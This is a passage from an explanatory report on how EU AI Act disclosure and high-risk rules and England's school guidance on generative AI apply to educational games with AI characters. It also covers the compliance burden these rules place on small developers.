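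A separate labelling duty applies to generated text published to inform the public about matters such as health or politics. It doesn't cover fantasy novels or chatbot answers that only one user can see, which suggests that it doesn't cover most live dialogue either. It is less clear whether it covers a finished story about malaria on a public website. The story's publisher can omit the label if a person takes editorial responsibility and someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed the text, including its facts. A spelling check doesn't count as review, nor does an automated review like SINE's. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the review, the exception no longer applies. This standard of review is sensible for any educational story, but here it only determines whether the text needs a label.

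### When a game judges its players

In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in fields such as education. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The disclosure duties mostly kept their original date. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, lists one exception. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, which has just passed, to add machine-readable marks.

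According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the high-risk category in education covers systems that decide who gets access to education, evaluate learning outcomes or monitor students during assessments. An AI mentor that chats about malaria does none of these. A game like En-join, whose model passes or fails players' answers, might count if a school uses it to evaluate what pupils have learned. Under Article 6, as given in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, a system in a listed category is always high-risk if it profiles people, which could affect a game that builds a picture of each pupil's abilities. A developer who believes that a listed system is exempt must document the reasons before release.

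The European Commission has drafted guidelines with examples for every high-risk area, but it doesn't regard the examples as exhaustive. Developers of unusual games will still have to judge for themselves.

The rules on bias concern harm to real people, such as discrimination by a grading system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, also lets developers of other AI systems process sensitive personal data to detect such bias, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. A developer could use this data to check whether a grading system is harsher on pupils from one ethnic group. Testing a story for stereotypes usually needs no such data, because its characters are invented.

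### England's standards for schools

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out what suppliers should provide when schools and colleges use their products. Its categories include tools for "learner engagement and interaction", though it doesn't mention games. It is guidance, but the education minister Olivia Bailey told Parliament that it contains safeguards developers "must meet" (Bailey, *Schools*, 2026).

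Several of the standards would help people trace errors. Products should log prompts and responses, be tested before a new model goes into use, and have a formal complaints procedure. But the automatic alerts for teachers cover harmful or inappropriate content and possible risks to a child's welfare, so the mentor's polite remark about touch would not trigger them.

The department also tells developers to avoid sycophancy and unjustified confidence. It accepts characters with names and personalities only where a task needs them, as in a clearly framed, time-limited role-play. That allows the triage patient, but not one who remains as a pupil's friend. The ban on misleading users is harder to apply to a suspect who lies as part of the lesson. A developer's obvious defence would be to frame the scene as fiction and correct the lie afterwards, but the standards don't discuss such a case.

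Game stores give buyers a little information about AI use. By mid-2025, the makers of 7,818 games on Steam, about 7% of its catalogue, had disclosed using generative AI in production or during play, according to *Supporting Serious Game Development with Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Some of those games generate dialogue live. Teachers can use these disclosures to work out what to ask about, but can't learn from them whether anyone has checked the AI's output.

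### The burden on small developers

A university team with one free, 20-minute game could reasonably find all this discouraging. To meet England's standards, the team would need to add welfare alerts, distress detection, time limits and reports on each pupil, and publish a plan for monitoring the effect on children's development. This could take more work than making the game. EU lawmakers acknowledge part of this problem. In the July regulation, they call the burden of the AI Act "heavier than expected", and they weakened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, partly because of its cost to smaller companies.

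The rules came with help for those who have to follow them. The July changes simplify paperwork for small and medium-sized firms, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. They also give somewhat larger firms priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Systems built and used solely for research are exempt from the AI Act, and small developers can rely on a model company's marking method if it meets the requirements. In England, the department is working with the University of Oxford on practical examples, and Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites contributions.

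The complaint is weak when applied to the notice that a character is AI, which takes a sentence or two, or to logs and retesting, which a careful developer needs anyway. It is stronger when applied to England's long list of monitoring features, because a small team has to build most of them even for a short game. Such a team could avoid many of these duties by generating the story in advance, having an expert check it and leaving the model out of the finished game, but pupils could then no longer ask the patient questions in their own words.
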